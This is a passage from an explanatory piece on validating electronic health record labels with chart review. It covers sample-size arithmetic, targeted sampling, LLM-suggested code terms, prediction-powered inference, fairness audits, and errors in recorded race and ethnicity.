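To estimate a sensitivity near 60% to within 10 percentage points, reviewers need about 92 ill patients (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1²). If 10% of patients are ill, finding that many takes about 920 randomly chosen charts, or about 307 hours of review at 20 minutes per chart. Estimating sensitivity separately in two groups takes twice as many charts. If 2% of patients are ill, each group needs 4,600 charts.

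Even with 92 ill patients in each group, a review would have only about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%. The same chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 55% would take about 370 ill patients per group, or 3,700 random charts.

Small groups need to be sampled separately. If group B made up a tenth of a health system's patients, a random sample of all patients would need 9,200 charts to include 920 from group B.

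Researchers should settle these numbers before chart review begins, according to *A strategy for validation of variables*. Teams often revise a case definition several times and review more charts after each revision. Without a fixed plan, they can stop as soon as a result looks favourable, or keep reviewing charts for a definition that more review will not make acceptable.

### Choosing the most informative charts

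If the aim is to answer one research question, some charts are far more useful to review than others. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025), Lotspeich, Kedar and colleagues asked whether a health index predicted a hospital stay or emergency visit within two years among 1,000 patients at a North Carolina health system. The index is the share of ten measurements, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, that are in an unhealthy range. The researchers could review only 100 of the patients' charts.

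They compared several ways of choosing the 100:

- Simple random sampling ignores everything already in the record.
- Case-control sampling takes 50 patients who had a hospital visit and 50 who did not. A balanced version also splits each half by whether the recorded index is high or low.
- Optimal stratified sampling sets the number of patients from each such category to make the final estimate as precise as possible. The best numbers depend on the answer to the research question, so researchers need a first round of reviews to estimate them.
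- Residual sampling fits a model to the unchecked data and picks the patients whose outcomes it predicted worst. These are people with a low predicted risk who were admitted, and people with a high predicted risk who were not.

The team reviewed charts in three rounds. First, four auditors read the same four pilot charts and agreed closely, with kappas of 0.90 for laboratory results and 0.81 for vital signs. The team then reviewed a balanced sample of 48 charts and used the error rates from all 52 to simulate the different designs. Residual sampling gave the most precise estimates at the low error rates they had found, so they used it to pick the last 48.

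Auditors reviewing the first 52 charts also discovered a fault in the data extraction. They could not find 31% of the extracted vital signs in the charts because the program had filled in values for visits, such as physical therapy, where nobody had measured them.

With unchecked data, each additional unhealthy measurement raised the odds of a hospital visit by 10% (interval 3% to 18%). The estimate was 21% (17% to 25%) after 52 chart reviews and 12% (9% to 15%) after all 100. The last two intervals come from overlapping data and should not be that far apart, so at least one was probably too narrow. The final interval may therefore overstate how much the reviews improved precision.

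Analysts can't weight each chart in a targeted sample by the number of patients it represents, as they would in a stratified review, because patients whom the model predicted well had no chance of selection in the last round. The results instead depend on a statistical model of how the recorded and true values are related. The same 100 charts would also be poorly suited to answering a different question.

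### Using codes to imitate the reviewers

The reviewers in that study also tried to fill in missing measurements. If a patient had no blood sugar test, they looked for a diagnosis such as diabetes and, if they found one, counted the missing result as unhealthy. This took about 100 hours for 100 patients. Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues tried to do the same with ICD codes in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (October 2025).

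The researchers' program searched the descriptions of each patient's codes for the clinicians' 20 terms. The researchers also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest more terms. Without examples, it suggested 656 terms, which matched 118 codes in the patients' records, fewer than the clinicians' 20 terms matched. Given the clinicians' terms as examples, it suggested 950, which matched 275 codes. Two clinicians reviewed those codes and kept 243.

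The 100 reviewed patients had 413 missing measurements. The reviewers and the program with the final list each filled in 45, but often not the same ones. The program filled in 28 values for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and the reviewers only 10. The reviewers had ignored infections they thought irrelevant, such as urinary tract infections. For several other tests, the reviewers found more values than the program did, probably because they could see results from earlier doctors.

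This difference matters for the remaining patients because, across all 1,000, the program filled in 531 of 4,009 missing values. Of those, 327 were for C-reactive protein, where it had differed most from the reviewers. Both the program and the reviewers could only fill a gap with "unhealthy", so filling a gap could only leave a patient's index the same or move it towards "unhealthy". An imitation of chart review is therefore still a proxy label, and its errors need checking.

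### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of treating machine labels as true, researchers can use them for everyone and then subtract their average error, which they measure on the reviewed charts. This is prediction-powered inference. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average, such as the share of patients who are ill:

estimate = average machine label among the *N* unreviewed patients + average of (chart verdict − machine label) among the *n* reviewed patients

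Suppose a machine reader finds 60% of the ill patients in group B and never labels a well patient as ill. It labels 6% of the unreviewed patients as ill. Reviewers read 400 random charts and find 40 ill patients, 16 of whom the machine missed. Those 16 are 4% of the charts, so the combined estimate is 6% + 4%, or 10%. The 400 charts alone also give 10%, but with a margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the combined estimate.

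The variance of the combined estimate has two parts:

variance = (variance of machine labels ÷ *N*) + (variance of the machine's errors ÷ *n*)

The first part nearly disappears when there are many unreviewed patients. The method is then more precise than using the reviewed charts alone if the machine's errors vary less than the illness itself. For a rare illness, this roughly means the machine must be wrong about fewer patients than are ill. The invented code fails this test when 1% of patients are ill, because the ill patients it misses make up 0.4% of all patients and it wrongly marks another 0.99% as ill. Adding its labels would raise the variance by 40%.

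A refined version, called PPI++, avoids this loss by multiplying the machine labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in such cases, chosen from the data. If the labels carry no information, the weight is zero and the estimate uses only the reviewed charts. Chen and colleagues show that, with many unreviewed patients, the saving in charts is about equal to R², the squared correlation between the machine's label and the chart verdict. A label with an R² of 0.5 halves the number of charts that reviewers must read. For yes-or-no labels, R² follows from sensitivity, specificity and the true rate:

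| Label | Share of patients ill | Charts saved |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reader, sensitivity 85%, specificity 99% | 10% | 75% |
| Diagnosis code, whole cohort | 10% | 49% |
| Diagnosis code, group A | 10% | 59% |
| Diagnosis code, group B | 10% | 39% |
| Diagnosis code, rarer illness | 1% | 22% |

Even an ordinary diagnosis code can therefore halve the chart review needed to estimate how common an illness is. But the code helps least in group B, where it misses cases most often, so group B needs about 50% more reviewed charts than group A for an equally precise estimate. If a hospital split its reviews evenly, its estimate would be less precise for group B, which has worse records.

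This method requires the reviewed charts to be a random sample or to be weighted to represent one. Researchers should not tune the model on the same charts they use for correction, unless they rotate which charts serve each purpose. Any mistakes the reviewers make carry into the result, because the formula treats their verdicts as the truth.

### Two tests on health records

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, used a related idea to audit the fairness of a model that identifies depression from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients in Boston. Experts had labelled 872 patients, and another 28,766 had no label. The audit compared White patients with the 27% who were not White, so only about 235 of the labelled patients belonged to the smaller group.

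Within each group, the researchers used the labelled patients to fit a regression that estimated the chance of depression from the model's score, its yes-or-no classification, and the patient's age, sex, marital status and insurance. They applied the regression to the unlabelled patients and calculated the model's sensitivity from those estimates. Always including the score and the classification makes the regression's errors cancel out on average, even if the regression is not quite right.

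The variance of the estimated gap fell by at least 43.5%, as if experts had labelled about 1,540 patients instead of 872. The audit found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In one simulation, an older method that relied on stricter assumptions produced 95% intervals that contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. The extra labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate. When the smaller group had about 40 labelled patients, every method's intervals were too narrow.

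The other test concerns immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that treat cancer by releasing the immune system, which can then attack healthy organs. Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, asked whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to have these side effects. Reviewers had checked the charts of all 1,026 of the study's patients at Northwestern Medicine, so the researchers could hide most of the reviewers' findings and see how well a partial review would have done.

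| Data used | Hazard ratio for side effects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes alone | 1.53 | 1.12 to 2.09 |
| Full chart review | 0.93 | 0.67 to 1.29 |

A hazard ratio above 1 means that patients with an autoimmune disease have side effects at a higher rate than patients without one. The codes showed a significant increase in that rate, but chart review did not. Both sets of codes were poor, with a sensitivity of 26.3% for autoimmune disease and a specificity of 33.3% for side effects. One plausible cause of the false result is that patients who see doctors more frequently collect more codes of both kinds.

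To make the correction, researchers estimate the hazard ratio three times, using the chart verdicts for the reviewed patients, the codes for those same patients, and the codes for the unreviewed patients. If the two code-based estimates differ, the reviewed sample is probably unusual by chance, and the method adjusts the chart-based estimate accordingly.

On average over 100 random choices of which verdicts to hide, the corrected estimates were close to the full review, mostly because of the reviewed charts. With about 15% of patients reviewed, adding the codes made the interval for autoimmune disease only 6% narrower, about as much as reviewing 13% more charts would. For one group of cancer drugs, the interval was 23% narrower. The gains shrank as the share of reviewed patients rose. In simulations with 10% of outcomes reviewed, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 95% of the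 time.

### Training a model with reviewed charts

Correcting a statistic takes far fewer charts than training a model, and developers have several ways to use the few they have.

The simplest way to use a reviewed sample is to train a model only on its labels. But if 10% of patients are ill, 920 random charts contain only about 92 ill patients, enough only for a model with a handful of features. In UK Biobank, even about 500 positive tests for kidney disease were too few for a logistic regression with 627 features.

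Choosing which charts to review, rather than drawing them at random, may improve the models trained on them. Wang, Hurst and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Coverage Sampling to Enhance Clinical Chart Review Coverage*, sort patients into clusters by clinical features and draw the same number from each, so that unusual patients are not left out. They repeat the draw many times and keep the sample that leaves the fewest patients far from any reviewed one. In simulations with small subgroups, models trained on 120 charts chosen this way had AUROCs 0.03 to 0.05 higher than models trained on random charts. Without subgroups there was no difference. They also trained models on 100 real charts to identify which patients with a positive Covid-19 test had been admitted because of Covid-19. There the AUROC gain over random charts was 0.02, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.04, so it may be due to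 chance.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, training it first on codes for everyone and then briefly on the reviewed charts. The model learns which features go together in the first stage, and the second adjusts it towards the true condition. The simplest version of the second stage only rescales the scores within each group, so that the 7.9% and 5.9% in the invented groups both become 10%. This corrects the level of risk but not the order of patients within a group.

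Reweighting keeps the codes but changes how much each one counts. If reviewers find that a code catches half of the ill patients in group B and never marks a healthy one, training can count each coded patient as two ill patients and minus one healthy patient. In a group with 500 ill patients, the 250 coded ones then count as 500, and the negative count cancels the 250 uncoded ones that the label wrongly counts as healthy. The method assumes that the code misses the same share of every kind of ill patient in the group, which was false for all three conditions in UK Biobank.

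Developers can also change the label, as in the 2019 study of health spending. They don't need chart review for this if everyone's records already contain a better label, although reviewing a small sample of charts can show whether it really is better.

There is little evidence comparing these choices. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) notes that label-correction methods perform differently at different levels of error, and that little research has tested their effect on fairness. Its experiments deliberately add errors to the labels, which allows a controlled comparison, but these errors may not resemble the way doctors miss illnesses. In the more realistic UK Biobank comparison, training directly on a small set of blood results worked as well as correcting the recorded label, or better. This result favours direct training when the true condition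 is cheap to measure, but it is weaker evidence about illnesses that only a chart review can establish.

Whichever method they choose, developers need to keep some reviewed charts out of training, because otherwise they can test the new model only against the old label. When they have only a few hundred reviewed charts, each one they keep for testing leaves one fewer for training.

### Errors in recorded race and ethnicity

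Corrections by group also depend on the record placing patients in the right group. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* (McAdam, Richard and colleagues, 2025) compared race and ethnicity in the US military's health database with what 6,009 people reported in a questionnaire.

| Self-reported group | Sensitivity, service members and retirees | PPV, service members and retirees | Sensitivity, family members |
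|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 96% | 35% |
| Black | 90% | 92% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 80% | 93% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 84% | 95% | 28% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 62% | 57% | not given |

The figures for family members are low mainly because the database had no race or ethnicity for about 63% of them. Their enrolment form has no question about either. The comparison also left out people who reported more than one race, including 7.6% of service members and retirees, because the database can record only one.

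Recording patients in the wrong group usually makes differences between groups look smaller. If a random fifth of each invented group were recorded as belonging to the other, the code's sensitivity would appear to be 66% in group A and 54% in group B, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

Data on race can also reach a database late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary care practices. For 73% of them, race reached the database later than it could have, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days. Some of that delay arose when practices sent in their data rather than when they asked the patient.

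The researchers reconstructed the estimates an analyst would have made just after the first quarter of 2018, when 59% of the patients in that quarter's data had a recorded race, and compared them with estimates from the complete data. Patients whose race was recorded later were older, saw doctors more often and were less healthy, so the early estimates were mostly too low. The estimated share of Hispanic patients who had had a glycated haemoglobin test was 5.6 points too low. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an analyst compares two groups, so the average error in the gaps between groups for this test was 1.3 points. Estimates for single practices were less reliable, and 13% of them were wrong by more than 10 points.

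The usual method of guessing race from names and addresses identified Hispanic patients well (AUROC 0.94) but American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly (0.68), and it often overestimated rates of illness and testing in minority groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race shrinks estimated disparities towards the majority group even when most of the guesses are right. A chart review covers only a few hundred patients, so researchers can ask them their race directly, as in the military study.
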